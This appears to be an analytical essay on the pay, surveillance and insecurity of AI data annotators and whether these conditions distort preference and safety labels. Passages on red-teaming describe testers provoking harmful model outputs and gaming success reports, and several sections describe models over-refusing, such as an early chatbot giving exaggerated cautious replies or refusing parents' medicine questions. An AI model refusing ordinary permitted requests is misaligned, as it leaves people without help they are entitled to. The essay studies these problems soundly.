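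Platforms can monitor annotators' screens to check their hours. Scale told Reuters that some projects use a tool that records time and screen activity, and that contributors opt in and switch it on themselves, according to The Straits Times. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) describes terms published by Outlier in August 2026 that allow the company to take a screenshot about once a minute on selected projects. Outlier warns that the screenshots may capture private messages. The tool should stop people from billing for time away from the desk, but it can't record the time someone spends reading guidelines before switching it on.

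Fear of removal discourages annotators from making any of these reports. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, quotes Outlier's terms, which let the company keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides that a worker has broken the rules. An annotator who complains therefore risks past earnings as well as future tasks. One woman in the Rest of World investigation that Cook summarises feared losing the work because a health condition kept her at home and she had no other income.

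Some evidence suggests that such fears are reasonable. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic raters lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. It also says that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to take legal action together. The reports don't prove that GlobalLogic dismissed people for complaining, but other raters could easily draw that conclusion.

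Confidentiality agreements make it harder for annotators to get help. The Spanish mathematician who described his tasks to La Nación withheld his name because Outlier's terms forbid him to disclose confidential information, and Victoria did the same when she spoke to bianet. An annotator who thinks an instruction is wrong may not know whether she can show it to a colleague, a union or a lawyer.

Okinyi and Oyange (2026) used European data protection law to obtain employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had signed but never received from their employers. Workers outside Europe can therefore sometimes use European law to get their own documents. These moderators worked for outsourcing companies, so their case doesn't show what freelancers receive.

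Some annotators can appeal a platform's decisions. In 2017 several German platforms and the trade union IG Metall set up an ombuds office to settle disputes between online workers and the companies that had signed a code of conduct. Clickworker, which sells training data for AI, was one of the companies that signed. The office's board includes a worker and a union representative, so the platform doesn't judge its own decision. The large American platforms never signed the code. No comparison shows whether annotators with access to such an office report more errors.

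### The complaints about surveillance at Outlier

Workers who want to challenge a decision about their account need to know what the platform has recorded about them. Access to this information is one of the issues in noyb's five complaints of October 2026 against Scale AI. Each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker and went to the regulator in the country where that person lives and works (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single country's regulator takes the lead. No regulator has ruled on the allegations.

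The complaints first allege that Outlier placed up to 19 trackers on workers' devices without a valid legal basis. Some allegedly recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the data could be used to recreate the whole work session as a video. According to noyb, trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook also received personal data, and its lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser questioned why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks people are working on.

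SocialMag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d'Outlier* notes that the technical evidence covers only the sessions the investigators examined, not every Outlier account. Centrum.cz also notes that sending data to an advertising company doesn't prove that the company used it to target advertisements.

The second allegation concerns identity checks run by the company Persona, which require a video of the worker's face and a copy of an identity document. AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* quotes noyb calling this "an invasive biometric verification to earn money". One worker told La Nación she had been through the checks seven or eight times in two years. The trade in accounts gives Outlier a real reason to repeat the checks, since an account's owner can pass the first one and then hand over the password. The regulators will have to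 decide whether the checks are proportionate to that problem.

noyb alleges that four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and that none got an answer. According to SocialMag, the French complainant wrote to Outlier in February and to Persona in May, and received only an acknowledgement from Persona. European law normally gives a company one month to respond to such requests.

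Scale replies that it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent, uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately, and doesn't sell workers' personal data.

The data could influence the labels if it affects who gets work. Ciraolo reports DiPLab's claim that an automated system assigns Outlier's tasks using data on workers' performance and behaviour. An annotator who stops typing and moving the mouse to think about a difficult comparison might worry that the system will record her as idle. Neither DiPLab nor noyb has shown that Outlier penalises such pauses. But she can't rule it out as long as the company doesn't explain how it assigns tasks, so she may think it safer to look busy than to pause.

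Ride-hailing drivers have already used the same law. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give several drivers information about the automated decisions behind their account closures, after finding that human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined the delivery platform Glovo over game-like incentives that Le Bonniec compares with Outlier's bonuses.

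## Do pay and insecurity change the quality of labels?

To settle this question, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators different rates of pay, amounts of unpaid time or chances of further work, and then compare the quality of their labels. No known study has done this with unpaid time or job security for people who compare chatbot answers. The nearest is an experiment with golden questions (items with known answers, hidden among ordinary tasks), but its purpose was to test how well such questions reveal careless work.

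Researchers testing whether pay and insecurity affect label quality would have to recruit annotators before assigning their pay. If one advertisement offered $15 an hour and another $40, the better-paid group might produce better labels simply because more experts applied. The experiment would also have to run for weeks, because annotators wouldn't come to depend on a ten-minute job.

Measuring quality is harder. Agreement with a reviewer isn't enough, because insecure annotators may agree with him by copying his taste. Researchers could instead use a self-consistency check, which shows an annotator the same pair of answers twice. Let η again be her commitment rate, the share of pairs she judges with care, and suppose her careful judgements never change. She repeats her choice whenever she is careful both times, and half the time otherwise, so

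chance of the same choice twice = η² + (1 − η²)/2 = (1 + η²)/2

An annotator who is careful 90% of the time makes the same choice on 90.5% of the pairs she sees twice, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so on 82%. If unpaid training lowered care from 90% to 80%, about 250 repeated pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop, or more if each annotator supplied many of them. A large platform could collect these with very little work.

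This check would miss an annotator who consistently reports the reviewer's taste instead of her own, so the researchers would also need to ask annotators for their opinions in confidence.

### Experiments on other kinds of work

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. They randomly varied the pay from nothing to 10 cents per set. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately. These workers also thought their work was worth more, so they apparently felt no better paid than the others. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the method of payment mattered more than the amount. Workers paid only for completed puzzles did better work for less money than those paid for each word they found.

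*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho et al., 2015) tested bonuses for good work on the same site. The bonuses improved quality when people proofread a text or looked for differences between pictures, but not when they transcribed handwriting or speech. The researchers concluded that a bonus improves quality only on tasks where extra effort improves the result. Proofreaders find more spelling mistakes when they reread a page, but looking longer at an illegible word doesn't help a transcriber read it.

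Preference labeling probably includes some tasks where extra time improves the label and others where it makes little difference. An annotator who looks up the claims in two medical answers may find an error she missed at first. If the answers differ only in tone, another ten minutes may not change her choice.

The threat of rejection may already work like a bonus. Mechanical Turk lets customers refuse to pay for poor work, and Ho and colleagues' experiments suggested that workers therefore treat even a flat payment as partly dependent on quality. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested a range of incentives on people who answered questions about a website's content. The most effective ones combined money with a reason to think about what other workers would answer, such as a warning that disagreement would reduce their pay. These questions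 had correct answers, so predicting other workers' answers led people towards the correct ones. With preference labels, the same warning could teach people to guess the popular choice.

The best experimental evidence on how the promise of further work affects quality comes from the laboratory. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004), Brown, Falk and Fehr had some participants pay others, who then chose what quality to supply. When nobody could enforce the agreed quality, the people paying stopped dealing with anyone who supplied poor quality. This threat was a powerful incentive, and the relationships that lasted had high effort from the start. But the people paying could see the quality they received, which a platform that buys preference labels usually can't do.

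Changes in pay may affect people more than the level of pay does. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2013) hired temporary workers to catalogue library books. An unexpected wage cut lowered their output for the rest of the job, while an unexpected raise had no effect. In *When 3+1 > 4*, Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016) did find a benefit from giving online data-entry freelancers a surprise raise, but none from paying them the higher wage from the start. These results matter for annotators because platforms do cut rates, as with the video-labelling work that reappeared at $16 an hour instead of $21. However, both studies mostly measured how much work people did, and an annotator who resents a pay cut might work more slowly without judging any worse.

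Researchers have also tested whether it matters if workers know what their labels are for. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner employed about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. Workers who were told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers labelled more images than a group who were told nothing, but the quality of their labels was about the same. Others were told that their work would be thrown away, and the quality of their labels fell. Annotators who don't know what their labels are for resemble the group who were told nothing.

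These experiments suggest that raising the rate alone wouldn't improve quality much, while changing the terms attached to it might. But nearly all the participants did a short job, usually one where the questions had correct answers, and none had spent weeks waiting unpaid for a project. The results don't show how people label when they live on this income and fear losing it.

### Anthropic's two groups of workers

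Anthropic used workers on two kinds of pay when it collected feedback for an early chatbot. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, so each supplied between four and six times as many, on average, as an Upwork worker.

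Bai and colleagues explain this in two ways. The Mechanical Turk workers chose to take on more work, and their pay gave them a reason to finish conversations quickly. The researchers also found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork because of the hourly pay, though this was their impression and they report no measurement of it.

The case fits the theory that pay per task rewards speed, but pay wasn't the only difference between the two groups. Anthropic picked its Mechanical Turk workers from the roughly 20 people who had already produced the most data, so it had selected for high output before the difference in pay could have any effect. The two sites also attract different people, and the paper doesn't report the hours each group worked or the quality of its labels.

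Workers can finish conversations quickly and still choose carefully, because short, simple questions get short answers, which take little time to compare. To isolate the effect of pay, Anthropic could have moved a random half of its Mechanical Turk workers to an hourly rate and given both halves the same pairs to judge.

On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers overall about 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects. Yet these workers had better conditions than many annotators on today's platforms. Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, gave Mechanical Turk workers bonuses when technical problems held them up, and answered questions on Slack every day.

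Low agreement was partly a result of Anthropic's own choices. It let workers interpret "helpful" for themselves, and it screened them on how well they wrote without checking how often they agreed with anyone else. It also didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, though they could have found this out by clicking.

### What annotators read before they choose

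In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how people read when they label preferences. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers blurred the text on the screen except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's movements showed which words each person looked at and for how long. The 300 participants came from Prolific, and each received $3 for a short tutorial and ten pairs.

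Many of the annotators didn't read answers to the end. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). This can be sensible, because if an answer is based on a misunderstanding of the question, its last paragraph is unlikely to make it good. But someone who stops early will miss, for example, a wrong dose in the final sentence of an otherwise good medical answer.

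Skipping words didn't predict disagreement. People who agreed with each other had looked at 58% of the words and people who disagreed at 57%, a difference that could easily be chance. Even careful readers would score well below 100%, since people barely pause on words like "the". People who reread text agreed more often, which fits the idea that effort helps, but those who went back and forth between the two answers agreed less often.

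People who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. For two answers of average length, that is about 92 seconds instead of 86. The most likely explanation is that closely matched answers take longer to compare and also cause more disagreement. If so, a platform can't assume that a slow label is a careful one, and a tight time limit would most harm the labels for pairs that need the most thought.

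De Langis and her colleagues paid everyone the same $3, so their study can't show whether better pay would have made people read to the end. A flat fee does reward finishing quickly, though, and nobody risked losing future work by skimming. Participants also had to move a pointer to uncover each word, which is an unnatural way to read, and some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

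### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels may not record a preference. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions they have no opinion on, and give a different answer when asked again. The researchers looked for the same behaviour in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness on a scale of 0 to 100.

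Researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is less certain. The main results give 20%, but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold covers many more pairs and gives about 55%.

Some of the PRISM cases involved an identical prompt and reply. One person scored a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 such contradictions and attributed 25 to people having no real opinion. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot, weighing different considerations each time, as with a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like failures to read or understand the task, and one looked like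 a real but unsettled view.

These are the researchers' interpretations, and because they started with contradictions, the 44 cases don't show how common each kind is among ordinary labels. Some cases may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants often scored several chatbots' replies side by side, so a greeting could have got a low score because a livelier one was next to it.

PluriHarms looked at prompts that made the same request in different words. On three such pairs, 17% of the scores were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

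The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into categories such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within a category / average variance of random sets of her scores

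A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores within a category vary as much as scores picked at random, and a ratio near 0 means she gives everything in the category nearly the same score.

The researchers divided the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers then drew panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The researchers don't report how many prompts they used in this analysis, so readers can't recalculate the 18.6%.

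This filter removed half of the annotators. Removing half at random might also reverse some close verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many it would reverse.

A high ratio can also reflect good judgement. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a question about how schools keep records to a request for a stranger's home address. One annotator scores them 20, 35, 60, 80 and 95, a variance of about 960. If random sets of her scores have an average variance of 900, her ratio is 1.06, and she appears to be answering at random. Another annotator scores all five prompts 90, so his ratio is a perfect 0. He looks more consistent and stricter, so the measure itself may produce part of the link between consistency and high harm scores.

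The contradictions on identical or reworded prompts are therefore better evidence of unreliable labels than the 18.6% figure. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but if the link with strictness is real and less reliable annotators tend to be more lenient, adding more of them won't correct the average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

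The study didn't examine pay, but the researchers found that annotators' personal characteristics, including income, explained almost none of the variation in their ratios. This is only weak evidence against an effect of insecurity, because income doesn't show how much a person depends on annotation work or fears losing it. The researchers also argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, since people who passed attention checks still contradicted themselves. However, an annotator can pass an attention check and still skim other prompts.

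### Why careful annotators disagree

Poor conditions are only one possible reason annotators disagree. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether the format of the task affects disagreement. They gave 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data to 33 students in a graduate computer science course. For each pair, two students chose the better answer or neither, and at another time they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

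The two students made the same choice 59% of the time when comparing answers, and agreed 54% of the time when the researchers worked out preferences from their separate scores. But only about a quarter of the pairs that produced strong disagreement did so in both formats. A student's own scores and comparisons matched just 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the particular pair. Random error could produce the same pattern, since careless mistakes would also fall on different pairs each time. Telling the two explanations apart would have required the students to repeat the task in the same format.

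Anthropic's workers, de Langis's participants and these students all judged conversations from the same collection, but under very different conditions. The workers had regular tasks and daily contact with the researchers, the Prolific participants did a single job for $3, and the students took part through their course. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time, the Prolific participants agreed with the original labels 59% of the time, and pairs of students, who could also choose neither answer, agreed with each other 59% of the time. These figures measure slightly different things and can't rule out an effect of conditions, but they suggest that much of the disagreement would remain even if conditions improved.

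Vague criteria probably explain part of it. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately didn't define "quality" for the students. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Each can apply their own meaning consistently for months, so checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels won't reveal the problem. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors had more detailed instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time, although OpenAI had also selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

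Differences of opinion matter most where values are involved. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to label misogynistic hate speech in tweets. Right-leaning workers marked 42% of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers 29%. Left-leaning workers matched the researchers' labels 70% of the time and right-leaning workers 63%. But those labels were the judgments of three of the researchers, so a worker who disagreed with them wasn't necessarily careless.

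A lack of expertise can look like inconsistency. In PluriHarms, 5% of annotators gave very different scores to two ordinary questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, while 24% did so for the two reactor prompts. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor may have to judge by how alarming the words sound. Annotators won't learn nuclear engineering because they are paid more or promised another project, although higher pay might attract people who already know it.

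These causes should leave different traces in the data.

| Cause | Same annotator, same pair, a week later | What should reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | Often changes her choice | More time, or a reason to take care |
| Difference of opinion | Usually makes the same choice | Nothing, if the developer wants people's opinions |
| Vague criteria | Usually the same, once she has settled on a meaning | Clearer instructions |
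| Task format | Usually the same, unless the format changes | A different way of asking |
| Lack of expertise | May change, especially if the wording does | Annotators who know the subject |

The causes also overlap. If a platform doesn't pay for reading the guidelines, annotators may skip them and rely on their own idea of "helpful". Their labels would then look like the result of vague instructions, even though the cause was unpaid reading time.

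### When people keep disagreement to themselves

Insecurity could also make annotators agree more with each other. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other Mechanical Turk workers while they labelled tweets, and several said they put the instructions above their own views because they might not get paid otherwise. One called being subjective "a big no-no" for this reason. Another said she followed the customer's rules on hate speech even when she disagreed with them.

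*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, similarly concluded that workers in precarious jobs comply with customers to avoid financial penalties instead of giving honest opinions. Neither study compared secure and insecure workers. On Coyne's extension account, compliance is also what the customer wants, and one of the nine said that customers weren't looking for her opinion.

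The most suggestive interview was with a man in his sixties who had done this work for more than four years. He said his standing on the site gave him "a bit of power in the system to have your own stance", and that he left tasks that conflicted with his values. If other annotators are like him, greater security would make labels more honest but also increase disagreement, which a platform that measures quality by agreement would count as a drop in quality.

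## Are safety labels affected in other ways?

Annotators who produce safety labels deal with the same reviewers, time limits and unpaid hours as those who compare ordinary answers. Their work also differs in ways that could affect the labels. The material can be upsetting, the definition of "harmful" changes, real failures are rare, and missing a dangerous answer may matter far more than flagging a harmless one.

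*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for provoking failures in AI models, 38 of which relied on people. Some of the instructions never stated what counted as harmful, while others listed many categories with criteria for each. Detailed rules give annotators more guidance but also more to keep up with. If a developer decides that chatbots may now discuss doses of common medicines, an annotator who skips the update because reading it is unpaid will keep flagging those answers, making the same error each time.

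Harmful answers are rare, which makes it hard to tell which annotators are doing the job well. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 answers are harmful. An annotator who marks everything acceptable without reading it is right 99% of the time. Another annotator reads everything, catches nine of the ten harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 50 of the 59 answers she flags are fine, and she is right only 95% of the time, so a platform that looked only at accuracy would prefer the annotator who read nothing.

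### Penalties for missed harms

A parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would be dangerous for a small child. The chatbot gives the figure and tells the parent to call a poison helpline if the child may have taken more. An annotator considers the answer fine but thinks there is a 10% chance that a reviewer will call it harmful.

Suppose an annotator thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being harmful. If she loses $10 in future work for each harm she misses and nothing for flagging a harmless answer, marking this answer acceptable costs her $1 on average and flagging it costs nothing, so she flags it. If a needless flag also cost her $10, flagging would cost $9 on average, and she would mark the answer acceptable. These penalties are invented, because no known account describes a platform that punishes only missed harms.

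In general, she does best to flag an answer when

chance that it is harmful > cost of a needless flag / (cost of a needless flag + cost of a missed harm)

If a missed harm and a needless flag are equally bad for an annotator, she flags anything that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a missed harm is four times as bad, she flags anything with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. If needless flags have no consequences for her, she flags whenever she has any doubt that something is safe.

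The developer wants some caution. If it considers a dangerous answer four times as bad as a needless refusal, annotators should flag answers that are at least 20% likely to be harmful. The labels become too cautious when the annotator's penalties favor flagging more strongly than the developer's own priorities do. If ten out of 100 doubtful answers like this one were harmful, she would flag all 100, and all 90 mistakes would be safe answers labeled as harmful. A model trained on these labels might learn to refuse parents' questions about children's medicines.

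Models sometimes refuse too much, but not necessarily because of slanted labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that many early versions of their chatbot gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

The researchers blamed their models' excessive caution on their own data collection and training methods. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a good score on a dangerous request. The researchers had also asked workers to provoke harmful answers and pick the worse of two, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few of thoughtful replies. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. The paper mentions no penalty for annotators who missed harms, so a chatbot's excessive caution isn't evidence that a platform punished its annotators unevenly.

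Other working conditions could lead annotators to flag too few answers. If flagging an answer requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, an annotator who is short of time has a reason to accept it. Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores would fit this, though it could have other explanations.

### Payment only when the model fails

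Some annotators earn money only if they find something the model can't do. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by a research engineer writing as circe, describes a friend who did mathematics tasks for Outlier between lectures at a British university. He set a problem with a single final answer, and the model tried to solve it step by step. When it made a mistake, he marked and corrected the first faulty line, and the model tried again. Reaching a sound solution usually took up to three or four corrections. If the model quickly got the problem right, Outlier considered it too easy and paid him nothing.

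The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems at $25 an hour. If he spent two hours reviewing and two hours writing, and the model easily solved everything he wrote in one of those hours, he would earn $100 for four hours, half the advertised rate. This account is one person's experience as told by a friend, but AlgorithmWatch also found Outlier projects that paid only if the model failed within a time limit.

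The rule makes some sense for mathematics, because a model learns little from problems it can already solve. But in safety testing, unsuccessful attempts are useful too. If 100 skilled people try to get dangerous advice out of a model and two succeed, the developer needs to know about the other 98 to judge how well the model resists.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have used this rule in its early safety tests. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 American workers who tried to provoke harmful answers. Those on Amazon Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and those on Upwork received $20 an hour. The researchers mention no requirement that an attempt succeed.

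The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed used incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Contests probably come closest to the mathematics rule, since prizes usually go to people who succeeded. The large platforms don't publish the payment terms of individual projects, so it is unknown how often they apply that rule to paid safety work.

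Paying testers only for failures could lead them to write prompts that no real user would write. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a single template, changing a word or two each time, with little thought about whether the results were useful. The researchers attributed this to pay per task. Paying only for failures could make it worse, since testers would have a reason to repeat a template that had worked once.

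Testers might also claim failures that aren't real. Anthropic's workers each rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three other people later rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce. Agreement among each conversation's four raters was 0.32, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure. Leaving out the person who had made the attempt raised agreement slightly, to at most 0.55.

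As far as the paper shows, these workers earned nothing extra for claiming success, so their ratings aren't evidence of exaggeration. But the ratings do suggest that a tester with money at stake could easily exaggerate. Some attempts also involved specialist subjects, and the researchers weren't sure the workers knew enough to judge the answers. A tester might therefore sincerely report instructions as dangerous when they would never work.

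The most serious effect might be that testers abandon the hard cases. Suppose a project pays $50 for each failure a tester finds. On an easy subject, an attempt takes her 20 minutes and finds a failure half the time, so she earns $75 an hour on average. On a difficult one, an attempt takes an hour and succeeds one time in 20, so she averages $2.50 an hour. She will avoid the difficult subject, even if a failure there would do far more damage. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and no known study has measured it. Feffer and colleagues tested how instructions affect the results, but they used AI models as the testers, so their simulations couldn't show how people respond to money.

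### The strain of harmful material

Safety testers have to think of ways to make a model produce harmful material, then read it, describe how harmful it is and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this work carries mental health risks like those faced by content moderators, who read other people's posts to decide whether they break a website's rules. Many people in both jobs also have to keep their work confidential, which makes it harder to talk about what they have seen.

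Most of the evidence comes from moderators. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research finding that people who review child sexual abuse material can develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, at levels comparable to those of emergency responders. Some also have intrusive thoughts or become cynical and emotionally numb. The paper describes psychological research on safety testers as limited.

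*Locating Risk* (2025) cites studies that found trauma, burnout and changes in beliefs among people who annotate, moderate or generate harmful material. It also suggests that human workers increasingly get the sensitive tasks as software takes over the routine ones.

Anthropic's workers seemed to cope much better. Ganguli and colleagues reported that testers enjoyed the task, and that the reviewers who read their conversations generally felt few negative emotions. However, the testers chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to stay within their own risk tolerance. The reviewers, all recruited through Upwork, could talk to each other and the researchers on Slack.

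The reviewers' survey was also voluntary and came after ten tasks, so it would have missed anyone who found the work upsetting and left before then. The survey gives some reason to think good conditions help, but it doesn't show how a freelancer would feel after months of such material with nobody to talk to.

Those freelancers may have trouble getting professional help. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 23% of American data workers had health insurance through their employer. Most respondents were employees, and independent contractors generally don't get health insurance from the companies they work for.

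### Can annotators refuse this work?

Some projects let workers refuse harmful material. Ganguli and colleagues built a preview into their reviewing tool that let reviewers see part of a harmful conversation and skip the rest. Bai and colleagues warned workers that they might encounter upsetting material and often invited them to switch to ordinary requests for help. Google's 2024 rules for GlobalLogic's raters let them skip harmful prompts that required special consent.

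No known study shows whether freelancers on the large platforms lose later work if they refuse such tasks. Even if the platform never penalises refusals, an annotator on $20 an hour who declines a harmful task and waits an hour for another task loses $20. She would lose nothing if she could switch straight away to an ordinary task, as Anthropic's workers could. She may also fear that the system will give her fewer tasks in future, especially since DiPLab claims that Outlier assigns work using data on people's behaviour.

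A clear warning about harmful content helps a worker decide whether to take a task, but if she needs the money she may accept it anyway. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and Yang (2025) held design sessions with 15 people who set tasks, 11 crowd workers and three platform representatives to discuss how to tell workers about such content in advance. Researchers had largely neglected this question for crowd work.

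Refusals can also change the labels by changing who is left to judge. If the people most disturbed by threats stop labelling them, those who remain may have a higher threshold for calling something harmful. A developer using the labels to gauge public reaction would then underestimate how many people find such messages frightening. The developer should therefore keep track of who declines, though this doesn't justify making anyone read the threats.

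### Could strain shift many people's judgements together?

Most research on label bias studies lasting differences between annotators, such as politics or background. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask whether the same person judges differently under sustained strain. If many annotators work under similar conditions, strain might shift their preferences in the same direction.

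The researchers suggest two ways this could happen. An annotator might spend a week labelling violent material and still feel the strain when she returns to comparing ordinary answers. Or the comparisons themselves might be distressing, for example if users have written about abuse or suicide.

They predict that strained annotators will favour answers that respond to a user's feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he can't cope since his brother died. One answer has three sentences of sympathy and one that suggests a bereavement service. Another has one sentence of sympathy and three of advice. The researchers would score such answers with

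validation-to-redirection ratio = (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

The first answer scores 2 and the second 0.5. If the hypothesis is right, strained annotators will tend to choose the first, and a model trained on their choices will write more answers like it. The researchers also expect such a model to refuse less often when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. Penalties for missed harms would make it refuse more often, so a developer checking only the overall refusal rate could miss both effects.

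The researchers estimate the size of the shift by multiplying the share of labels made under strain by how much strain changes an annotator's choices. If strained annotators produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer, that answer's overall share rises by three points, perhaps from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

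It would also be hard to detect. Telling 53% from 50% would usually take about 4,400 independent labels in each of two groups. But people who share a platform, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may not judge independently. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so their labels contain only as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these numbers for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones.

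A proposed audit would let outsiders test the hypothesis by studying models' answers. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and cases on the border between support and refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. The auditor then measures, among other things, how soon each answer offers sympathy and how often the model refuses. If the hypothesis is right, the difference should be largest on prompts about distress and nearly absent on neutral ones.

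The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published how they trained it. The pilot can test whether the measurements work, but not whether strain affects human labels, because OpenAI's GPT-4o model supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in that training. The researchers acknowledge that even a positive result wouldn't identify the cause. They have published no results from the audit or the pilot, and they write that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Public evidence doesn't show whether strain from safety labelling carried over into preference ranking.

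A platform that already gives annotators both upsetting and ordinary tasks could test whether strain carries over from one to the other, and no one would have to see more harmful material. It could randomly assign each person to compare the same pairs of ordinary answers either before or after the upsetting work. If strain carries over, the two groups should choose differently. A longer version could also test whether the effect builds up over weeks.

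### Reasons to doubt the effect

Strain may not affect every annotator's labels in the same way. An annotator who has become numb might mark threats as acceptable, while one with intrusive thoughts might flag anything that reminds her of them. If both reactions were equally common, they would partly cancel out, leaving the labels noisier but with little overall bias.

Experienced annotators may also adapt. Someone who has learned the rules thoroughly may be able to apply them even when she is upset, but no known study has followed preference annotators long enough to find out. Getting used to the material could also make their labels less accurate, if someone who has read a thousand threats stops noticing the mild ones.

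Developers could rotate people out of safety work before the strain builds up. This should protect the annotators, but it might spread the effect to ordinary comparisons if they start those immediately afterward. A break between the two would be safer for the labels, but freelancers would lose income unless someone paid them for it.

Filtering out annotators who disagree with the majority has a similar weakness. If five annotators judge a pair and strain has changed the choices of three, the filter would remove the two whose judgement hadn't changed. To detect the shift, the developer would need to compare the labels with those of people who hadn't seen the upsetting material.

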